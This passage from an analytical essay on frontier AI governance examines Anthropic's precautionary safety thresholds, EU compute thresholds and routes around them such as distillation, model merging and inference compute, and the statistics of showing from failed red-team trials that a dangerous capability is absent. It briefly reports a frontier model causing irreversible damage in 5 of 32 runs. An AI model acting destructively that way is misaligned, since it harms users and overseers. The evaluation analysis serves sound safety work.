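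A forecast can trigger precautions earlier than a test can. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had missed such an acceleration before. Treating the threshold as met because of a forecast goes further than the Opus 4 decision, which concerned a model that already existed. But the public cannot see the forecasts, and Anthropic doesn't say in the prospectus which future models it has in mind.

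It is also unclear how much the finding requires. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold as a company but none of its models has, it could argue that this duty does not yet apply. That would be a strange result, because the redactions are the main reason the public needs an outside reviewer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case.

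On 30 November Anthropic announced two further steps that are not among the policy's plans for this threshold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might wait longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) notes that this wait could become longer.

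In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h is not enough. Two weeks seems very short for learning whether a new model is safe to use in research, when the laboratory trials in biology take months. Anthropic calls the two-week period a small first step and an experiment. On 2 December, its website still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current policy.

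### Whether the company bore a real burden

Supporters of the rule can point out that it worked in biology because it did not require proof. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025. In September 2026, several models later, the company could still say only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" the same kind of threshold. If Anthropic had waited for a definite answer, people might have had unfiltered access to increasingly capable models for those sixteen months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took this approach within about ten weeks, although no law required them to.

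Critics reply that a company cannot really bear a burden of proof if it also writes the rule and judges its own evidence. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it revised its AI research threshold, a week before the date that its August risk report covered. The revision made clear that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing.

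Anthropic published a reason for each change. It said that the main biological danger came from many people using a jailbroken model, and that an employee stealing the weights would add little to that danger. It also said that the research threshold was meant to detect self-reinforcing progress, and that steady progress might stay steady. These reasons are respectable, and the dates don't prove bad faith. But a litigant who could redefine the disputed point just before the hearing would be under little pressure, even with excellent reasons each time.

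Anthropic's record suggests that it followed the rule while the burden was small. It could launch Opus 4 on schedule, and later said it had implemented the safeguards "at reasonable costs". Reporting on sabotage risk was also manageable. When the next set of safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone, Anthropic replaced the commitment before having to meet it. This is decent evidence that developers will accept modest safeguards for a capability they cannot rule out, but little reason to expect them to accept ruinous ones.

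The November finding appeared in the prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The location matters because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, while members of the public have no comparable claim over a voluntary safety policy. A legislature that liked the precautionary rule could give it similar legal force by setting the threshold itself and having someone outside the company decide whether the evidence had ruled the capability out.

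## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

A presumption is fair only if the fact that triggers it makes the presumed fact likely. Courts presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived because nearly all such letters do. For training compute, the relevant measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often models with a dangerous capability exceed the compute threshold than models without it.

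Suppose ten of 60 models could help a novice make a virus and the other 50 are harmless. Eight of the ten dangerous models exceed the compute threshold, and so do ten of the harmless ones. Those rates are 80% and 20%, so exceeding the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 4. A model picked at random has a 17% chance of being dangerous (10 in 60). The chance is 44% for a model above the threshold (8 in 18) and 5% for a model below it (2 in 42).

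Compute helps predict which models are dangerous in this example, but more than half of the models above the threshold are harmless. The threshold is good enough for choosing which models to test first, but it is a weak basis for treating a model as dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, unless that treatment does the developer little harm.

The ratio can also change while the law stays the same. If chips become so cheap that all ten dangerous models and 40 of the harmless ones exceed the threshold, the ratio falls to 1.25. Once every model exceeds it, the ratio is 1 and the threshold no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Nobody has measured the real figures.

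### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the original case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they call it an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that regulators should use it to find models that deserve notification and testing, then use the test results to help determine what safeguards a model needs, rather than relying on compute alone.

The evidence for this use is good. A language model learns by predicting the next token of text, and its errors fall predictably as compute rises. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, shows this trend across 231 models. The relationship is tight enough that when a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates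 were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, a small error when the thresholds under discussion differ by a factor of ten. But Epoch AI checked only a handful of models, left out older and less efficient ones, and does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Erben and colleagues find that training compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Helping a novice grow a virus is much closer to a single task than to an average, so compute is probably a poor predictor of it. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. These presumably needed that much compute to learn how things look and move, so it isn't evidence that they can help with virology.

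### What changed after 2024

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds don't account for what people do with a model after training.

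Events soon supported her, beginning with OpenAI's release of the reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly trained with less than SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. A regulator who looked only at total compute would barely have noticed this extra training, but Erben and colleagues report that it improved the model's reasoning far more than its share of the compute would suggest.

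Small models have improved too. A model once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a standard set of school math problems. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that went from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Such models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so Erben and colleagues think that a lot of initial training remains a necessary foundation. If they are right, a compute threshold should miss few broadly capable models.

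But the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance keeps falling. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At eight months, performance that took 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 would take about 4×10^23 at the end of 2026, a 23-fold reduction. Across the plausible range, the reduction would be between 6-fold and about 150-fold. Model M used 2×10^25 operations, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Anyone who inferred from this that M was about as capable as GPT-4 would probably underestimate it badly.

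Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. Models that stay below it can also be more capable each year.

### How capability arises below the threshold

One route is distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing an existing model this way can cut the compute needed by up to about 90%. A student trained with 2×10^24 operations might then be as capable as a model trained without distillation using as much compute as Model M.

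The EU's count includes part of this. It covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among them. The compute a teacher uses to generate training data for its student should therefore count. Erben and colleagues would exclude data that developers could reuse for other models, which is hard to reconcile with the recital. They would also exclude the compute used to train the teacher, although most of the student's ability came from that training. But counting it would also be absurd, because every small model that learned from a large one would have the large model's total added to its own.

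Fine-tuning, or further training on selected material, is easier to count. If the original developer does it, the EU adds the compute to the total. But training a narrow skill can take so little compute that the total barely changes. Pistillo and Villalobos find that fine-tuning significantly improves a model's general performance only once it uses about 14% of the original compute, while narrow tasks can improve with much less. A company that fine-tuned another company's model on virology could therefore stay far below both 10^25 operations and the EU's one-third limit for modified models.

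Developers can also merge finished models into one. If a developer merged ten models trained with 10^25 operations each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's 10^25 operations rather than the total of 10^26, because merging doesn't add up abilities the way it adds up operations. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, though they know of no one who has.

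The EU's count leaves out inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. An answer that normally costs a cent would then cost $1 to $10, which might deter casual users but not someone planning an epidemic. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the EU threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators stretch the Act's wording "quite far". Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice consider inference compute when they assess risk, but only for models already in the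 stricter class.

Compute thresholds miss specialised biological models most completely. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Even ESM3, which is large for its field, used far fewer. A biological model can be small because it doesn't have to learn subjects like languages or law, so its low training compute is little evidence of what it can do with proteins.

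### The dispute over 10^25

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's list, which stops in the middle of 2025, has 33, plus 22 more that might exceed it. Only xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6×10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI labels speculative, were above 10^26. The numbers must be higher now, but nobody has published a reliable count for late 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

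These numbers worried the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code of practice. In July 2025 they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or explore triggers other than compute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it would cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

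*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for the compute threshold to be raised to 10^26 floating-point operations before the rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. It also asked the Commission to stop requiring developers to track compute used for synthetic data, which would reduce the total they compare with the threshold.

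The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops, but contains no formula for updating it automatically (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September.

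Raising the threshold would spare more developers of harmless models but miss more dangerous models. Of the 60 models in the earlier example, perhaps only five of the ten dangerous ones and two of the 50 harmless ones would exceed a higher threshold. False alarms would then fall from ten to two, but misses would rise from two to five. The likelihood ratio would rise from 4 to 12.5, making the presumption much fairer to the developers it still covered. A regulator who considered only this ratio would keep raising the threshold and miss more dangerous models.

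Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with precautionary safeguards, shows how awkward choosing a threshold could be. Epoch AI thinks its training probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a 10^26 threshold would have covered it. If training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the burden of proof would have moved to the Commission.

Supporters of a higher threshold reply that officials cannot examine hundreds of models properly, and that a presumption protects no one if officials don't have time to enforce it. The Act's wording also supports them, since it targets models that match the most advanced ones. A regulator worried about models giving a fixed level of help with weapons would instead have to lower the threshold over time, because more efficient training lets models reach that level with less compute.

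The compute threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run, so that it adjusts automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the workload manageable, but older models would lose coverage even if they were still dangerous. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a second, higher threshold with stricter duties, and the existing threshold could stay in place beneath it. That seems the better compromise because the existing duties are mild.

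### Triggers other than compute

A regulator could use capability as the trigger. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for replacing compute with benchmarks of specific dangers, such as whether a model has hazardous biological knowledge or can write working exploits for vulnerable software. This would catch a small, distilled model that a compute threshold would miss. But the benchmarks require a finished model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would have an incentive not to investigate their models' dangerous abilities.

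The industry submission concedes that benchmarks go out of date too quickly to provide legal certainty, so it proposes a capability test only as an optional alternative to compute. Developers could then use low test scores to exempt less capable models that exceeded the compute threshold. But the test would not catch dangerous models trained below the threshold, because their developers would choose to be judged on compute.

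Using several indicators helps only if the law specifies how to combine them. Suppose a benchmark flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, while compute flags 80% and 20% as before, and their errors are independent. A rule covering models flagged by either indicator would cover 94% of the dangerous models and 28% of the harmless ones. A rule requiring both flags would cover 56% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones. In practice the errors would probably overlap, so a second indicator would help less than these figures suggest.

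California's legislators considered two kinds of compute threshold for SB 1047. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft covered any model trained with enough compute to match the expected performance, on common benchmarks, of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That threshold would have fallen automatically as training became more efficient. The final bill instead required a model to exceed 10^26 operations and to cost more than $100 million to train, and the added cost requirement could only reduce the number of models covered.

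Erben and colleagues suggest a less burdensome way to use two indicators, which is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They intend this to catch developers that underreport compute, but it would also draw attention to honest developers' very efficient models, the ones a compute threshold is most likely to miss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. Such a company could not avoid the rules by releasing a smaller model or running dozens of small ones together. The rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as a spy stealing the company's training methods. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to update the threshold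 less often.

A company's budget is poor evidence about any particular model, though. The rules would apply to Model M if a company that spends $2 billion a year trained it, but not if a start-up trained an identical model. A start-up could probably afford to do so, since Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6×10^25 operations, nearly twice M's total, and Anthropic's chief executive put its cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. The company trigger is therefore a sensible way to decide who must have security staff and report to the government, but a bad reason to presume that a model is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose it for that purpose, and they acknowledge that nobody has found a property of models that is a better proxy than compute.

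### The data that would settle the question

To calculate an actual likelihood ratio, researchers would need to know how many models above and below the threshold have a given dangerous capability, and how many lack it. The compute figures are poor. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

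The figures on dangerous capability are skewed because developers run expensive tests mainly on their strongest models. If hardly anyone runs a laboratory trial with a small model, the published record will contain few dangerous small models, whether or not they exist. Compute will then look like an excellent predictor of dangerous capability simply because people used it to decide which models to test.

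A regulator could correct this by testing a random sample of models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations every year, using the same tasks and the same effort for each. The sample should include distilled models and reasoning models with a large inference budget, and biological models would need a separate sample. If dangerous models were about as common just below 10^25 operations as just above it, that number would deserve very little weight, even if compute predicts average benchmark scores well.

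## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent

Training compute can help decide which models to test, but someone then has to interpret the results. If Model M fails a dangerous task in all 60 attempts, its developer can't conclude from this alone that M is incapable of the task, because a model that succeeds one time in a hundred would also fail 60 times in a row more often than not.

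Statisticians treat a claim about ability as a claim about a rate. Let p be the probability that M succeeds in a single attempt. Someone chooses a limit, p0, low enough that a model below it counts as lacking the capability, and the developer tries to show that p is below p0. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) sets up the problem this way. The test is one-sided because a success rate far below the limit is not a concern. It starts from the assumption that p is at least p0, so the developer has to produce results that would be surprising if that were true. If a regulator had to prove danger, the test would start from the opposite assumption, and 60 failures would not support the regulator's claim.

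### What 60 failures rule out

If the attempts are independent, the probability of one failure is 1 − p, and the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run has a probability of exactly α, the error rate that the decision-maker will accept:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If model M fails all 60 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate per attempt, at an error rate of 5%, is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer, 5%, and is a quick way to check a developer's public claims.

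If M had succeeded once, the calculation would have to include the probability of exactly one success, and the bound would be the value of p that solves (1 − p)^60 + 60p(1 − p)^59 = 0.05, about 7.7%. The bound would rise by less than three percentage points, but one genuine success would prove that M can sometimes do the task, which no number of failures could have disproved.

"95% confidence" means that a model with a success rate of 4.9% or more would fail all 60 attempts at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that M's success rate is below 4.9%, but the chance that M is dangerous also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

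### How low the limit has to be

The limit matters because attackers can try more than once. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

| Limit on the success rate | Failures needed, with no successes, for 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | almost 100% |
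| 1% | 299 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10% |

M meets the 5% limit with one more failure than it needed, but that limit offers little assurance if thousands of people can use M. To show that the chance of any success in 1,000 tries is below 10%, testers would need about 28,400 failures and no successes. Whatever the number of tries, testers have to make about 28 times as many attempts as they expect attackers to make. For comparison, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a software evaluation of roughly 1,000 runs that typically takes at least one to two weeks.

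These figures assume that an attacker can tell which attempt worked. Someone who asks a model for 1,000 software exploits can run them all and keep the one that breaks in, but someone with 1,000 virology protocols, ten of them correct, would have to try them in a laboratory. A limit strict enough for biology may therefore be too lenient for hacking.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates where this approach stops being useful. Suppose testers can run 100,000 independent attempts and want to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers at a certain rate from one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, the odds that they have the worse model will fall by less than half even if no attempt produces a harmful answer. Kaur argues that for events this rare, the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of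 asking for larger benchmarks. At a rate of 1%, 138 attempts without a harmful answer are enough to halve the odds, so a fairly small benchmark can be informative about common failures.

### False alarms when the model is safe enough

A strict test can also fail models that should pass. Suppose the limit is 1% and a model's true success rate is 0.2%. The model will get through 299 attempts without a success only about 55% of the time (0.998^299), and the other 45% of the time the developer gets a false alarm. The test therefore has poor statistical power, which is the chance of correctly passing a model like this one.

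The developer can improve its chances of passing by running a longer test that permits a few successes. With 628 attempts and no more than two successes allowed, a model at the 1% limit still passes less than 5% of the time, but the model with a rate of 0.2% passes 87% of the time. The longer test is statistically sound, but a pass would be awkward to defend in public if the two successes were working plans for a weapon. People who think a capability is absent only if the model never displays it would reject the longer test, but they should then accept that many nearly harmless models will fail the shorter one.

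Testers can also reduce the number of attempts by checking the results as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, they calculate after each attempt how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other, and stop once the ratio crosses a boundary set in advance. In the example with rates of 1% and 0.2%, each failure slightly favours the lower rate, and testers can accept that rate after 355 failures in a row. Each success adds about 200 to the number of failures required. If the true rate is 0.2%, the test takes roughly 450 attempts on average instead of 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that sequential tests can save up to 40% of attempts, on average, when the capability is absent.

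They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting negative results were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Kaur found a similar problem with common benchmarks of harmful answers. With a 1% rate of harmful answers, AdvBench's 520 prompts give only a 23% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate, and HarmBench's 400 prompts give 19%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. But AdvBench is large enough to show that a single model's rate is below 1%, which takes only 299 answers with none harmful.

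### When 60 attempts count as 11

The formula treats every attempt as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose M's developer ran only six tasks, ten times each. If M lacks a step that one task requires, it will probably fail that task all ten times, and the last nine failures add very little evidence.

The usual correction for correlated attempts divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 60 attempts carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The upper bound on M's success rate rises from 4.9% to about 24%.

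Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends modelling the variation between tasks directly. If each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates that vary, the bound in this example is about 16%. Both figures are several times higher than the bound the developer would have published.

The correlation between attempts at the same task can plausibly exceed 0.5. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation was about 0.67. An evaluator who ran sixty attempts at just one of the tasks it always failed would have seen no successes, even though GPT-5 could often do tasks of that length.

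Repeated answers from the same people cause a similar problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background, who spent two months on several sets of written and multiple-choice tasks. Even if they gave many answers, these came from only ten people, so one unusually persistent participant could affect many of the results.

A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer many tasks to many attempts at each. Repetition is still useful if one task matters a lot and the model's behaviour varies. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found that a frontier model caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task it usually completed safely. A single run would have missed this 84% of the time. At that rate, a developer would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

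Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make these corrections. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. A reader can estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

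### Whether the tasks represent the threat

Even 3,000 independent failures support a conclusion only about the kind of task that M attempted. In principle, M could fail every test question yet answer nearly every question an attacker asks. More attempts at the same tasks cannot show that the test resembles the threat. They also cannot correct for weak elicitation, since a poor prompt will produce the same failure each time.

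Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. The benchmarks are therefore a poor sample of ordinary use, but they may still be a good sample of attacks, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attackers' queries, and Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

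In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, another ICML paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a much larger family of tasks. Suppose a regulator cares about a model's success rate in m different settings, such as use by novices, trained chemists and automated software. If the settings have nothing in common, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error in each estimated rate. Ten settings then need about ten times as many tests as one, and halving the acceptable error quadruples the number.

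Testers need far fewer tests if the settings overlap, because one pool of questions can then provide evidence about all of them. Wu and colleagues prove that it is enough to run a number of tests proportional to (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε². Here δ is the acceptable chance that any of the estimates is too far off, and V measures how badly the best shared pool represents the setting it covers least well. The number of settings, m, now matters only through its logarithm. Wu and colleagues also prove that testers cannot avoid the dependence on V, at least for a broad class of methods.

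Wu and colleagues' other main result shows how hard it is to prove that no input will ever work. Suppose a model takes strings of 40 binary digits, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and fails on all of them. A second model is identical except that it succeeds on a hidden block of 2,001 consecutive strings. A tester who makes 100 million queries will miss the block more than 80% of the time, and until a query hits it, the two models behave identically. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing queries more cleverly does not solve this problem, even if the tester knows that the model is a fairly small logical circuit. They expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

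How much this matters depends on how an attacker would find the block. The second model succeeds on about two inputs in a billion, so a person typing random strings is very unlikely to find one that works. But if somebody finds one and posts it online, everyone else can succeed on the first try. Failed attempts can therefore support a claim that success is rare under stated conditions, but claiming that no working prompt exists requires evidence about how the model works or what it learned.

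### Testing for several capabilities

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability, and whether they need to correct for running several tests depends on what they want to claim. Suppose a developer may release M without safeguards only if M passes ten separate tests, each with an error rate of 5%. If M has just one of the ten capabilities at the limit, it can be released this way only if it passes the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer therefore needs no correction to claim that all ten capabilities are absent.

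A developer needs more failed attempts per capability if it tests several capabilities and publishes a list of those it has ruled out. Suppose it tests ten, and rules each one out after 299 failures with no successes, which is meant to show that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the model's true success rate is 1% on all ten, there is about a 40% chance that the list wrongly includes at least one of them, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to 528 failures for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive this correction and a less strict one named after the statistician R. J. Simes.

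A requirement to pass all ten tests is hard on developers. A model with a success rate of 0.2% on each would pass all ten of the 299-attempt tests only once in about 400 tries. Its developer might want to repeat any test it failed, but a dangerous model given ten fresh batches of attempts would have a 40% chance of passing at least one. The decision-maker should therefore fix the number of attempts, or the rule for stopping, before testing starts, and require the developer to report every batch.

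If researchers looking for evidence of danger measure ten kinds of uplift and apply a strict correction for multiple comparisons, they are more likely to dismiss a real effect as chance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) therefore recommends lenient corrections and reporting both the corrected and the uncorrected results. This approach seems right for a warning that leads to more testing, but an uncorrected result is a weak basis for a lasting restriction.

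### Why "no significant uplift" is not "no uplift"

An uplift study compares two groups of people, and the results for both are uncertain. Researchers normally assume that the model makes no difference, then check whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, the researchers report no significant uplift. That may be because the model didn't help, or because the study was too small to detect the help it gave.

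Two well-known biology studies from 2024 used small groups. OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating a biological threat, with 25 people in each group. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, with four to six teams in each condition. Vaccaro and colleagues report that people with AI did 1.15 times as well as those without it in OpenAI's study and 0.94 times as well in RAND's, and that neither difference was statistically significant.

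A standard test comparing two groups of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With five teams in each group, the difference has to be about twice the standard deviation. The RAND study could therefore have failed to detect substantial help to its teams. Vaccaro and colleagues include both studies, along with others by Anthropic and Meta, among the underpowered designs that dominate this research.

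The best evidence about laboratory work comes from the trial with 153 novices that CSIS cited, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned the novices, who had little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no scientific protocols and had to work out which materials they needed.

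Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish, and planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled data from all the tasks,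 they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. He also warns that such trials may understate what models can do in practice, because many participants are slow to learn to use the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of a failed experiment.

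### What an equivalence test would require

A researcher who wants to show that AI makes no important difference can use an equivalence test. She chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large unless the data show that it is smaller. The standard version uses two one-sided tests to check that the effect is neither too far above zero nor too far below it. A safety regulator needs only the test for effects above zero, because it has no reason to worry about a model that makes attackers less effective.

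Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect a benefit, but their counts allow a rough equivalence test. The upper limit on the increase in completion is about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The trial would have easily passed this test with a margin of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. It would have narrowly failed if the margin had been a doubling of the success rate.

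These results are compatible because doubling a low rate adds only a few percentage points. A rise from 4% to 8% may seem small to a participant, but it would double the number of successful attackers. Someone therefore has to choose the margin of acceptable uplift before seeing the data, as Anthropic did when it set a limit of 2.8 times for Claude Opus 4.

If AI makes no difference and 6.6% of novices succeed with or without it, researchers would need about 365 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. The trial had 76 and 77 people in its two groups. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, though most of that was fixed costs, and says that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

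The choice of test also determines whether a study that is too small helps or hurts the developer. In an ordinary significance test, a small study will probably find no significant effect, which a developer can present as reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. In an equivalence test, a small study will probably fail to rule out such an effect, so a developer that wants a favourable result has to recruit enough participants.

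### An estimate on both sides of a threshold

The uncertainty can be much larger when a threshold concerns how difficult a task a model can do. METR measures this with a time horizon, the task length (in human expert time) at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

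Suppose extra safeguards applied to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week. The regulator could not prove that Opus 4.6 was above the threshold, and Anthropic could not prove that it was below. On the same evidence, the safeguards would therefore apply if Anthropic had the burden of persuasion, but not if the regulator did.

The interval is wide mainly because METR has few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Running the same tasks more often would not narrow the interval much. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. It was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR has labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported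 that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

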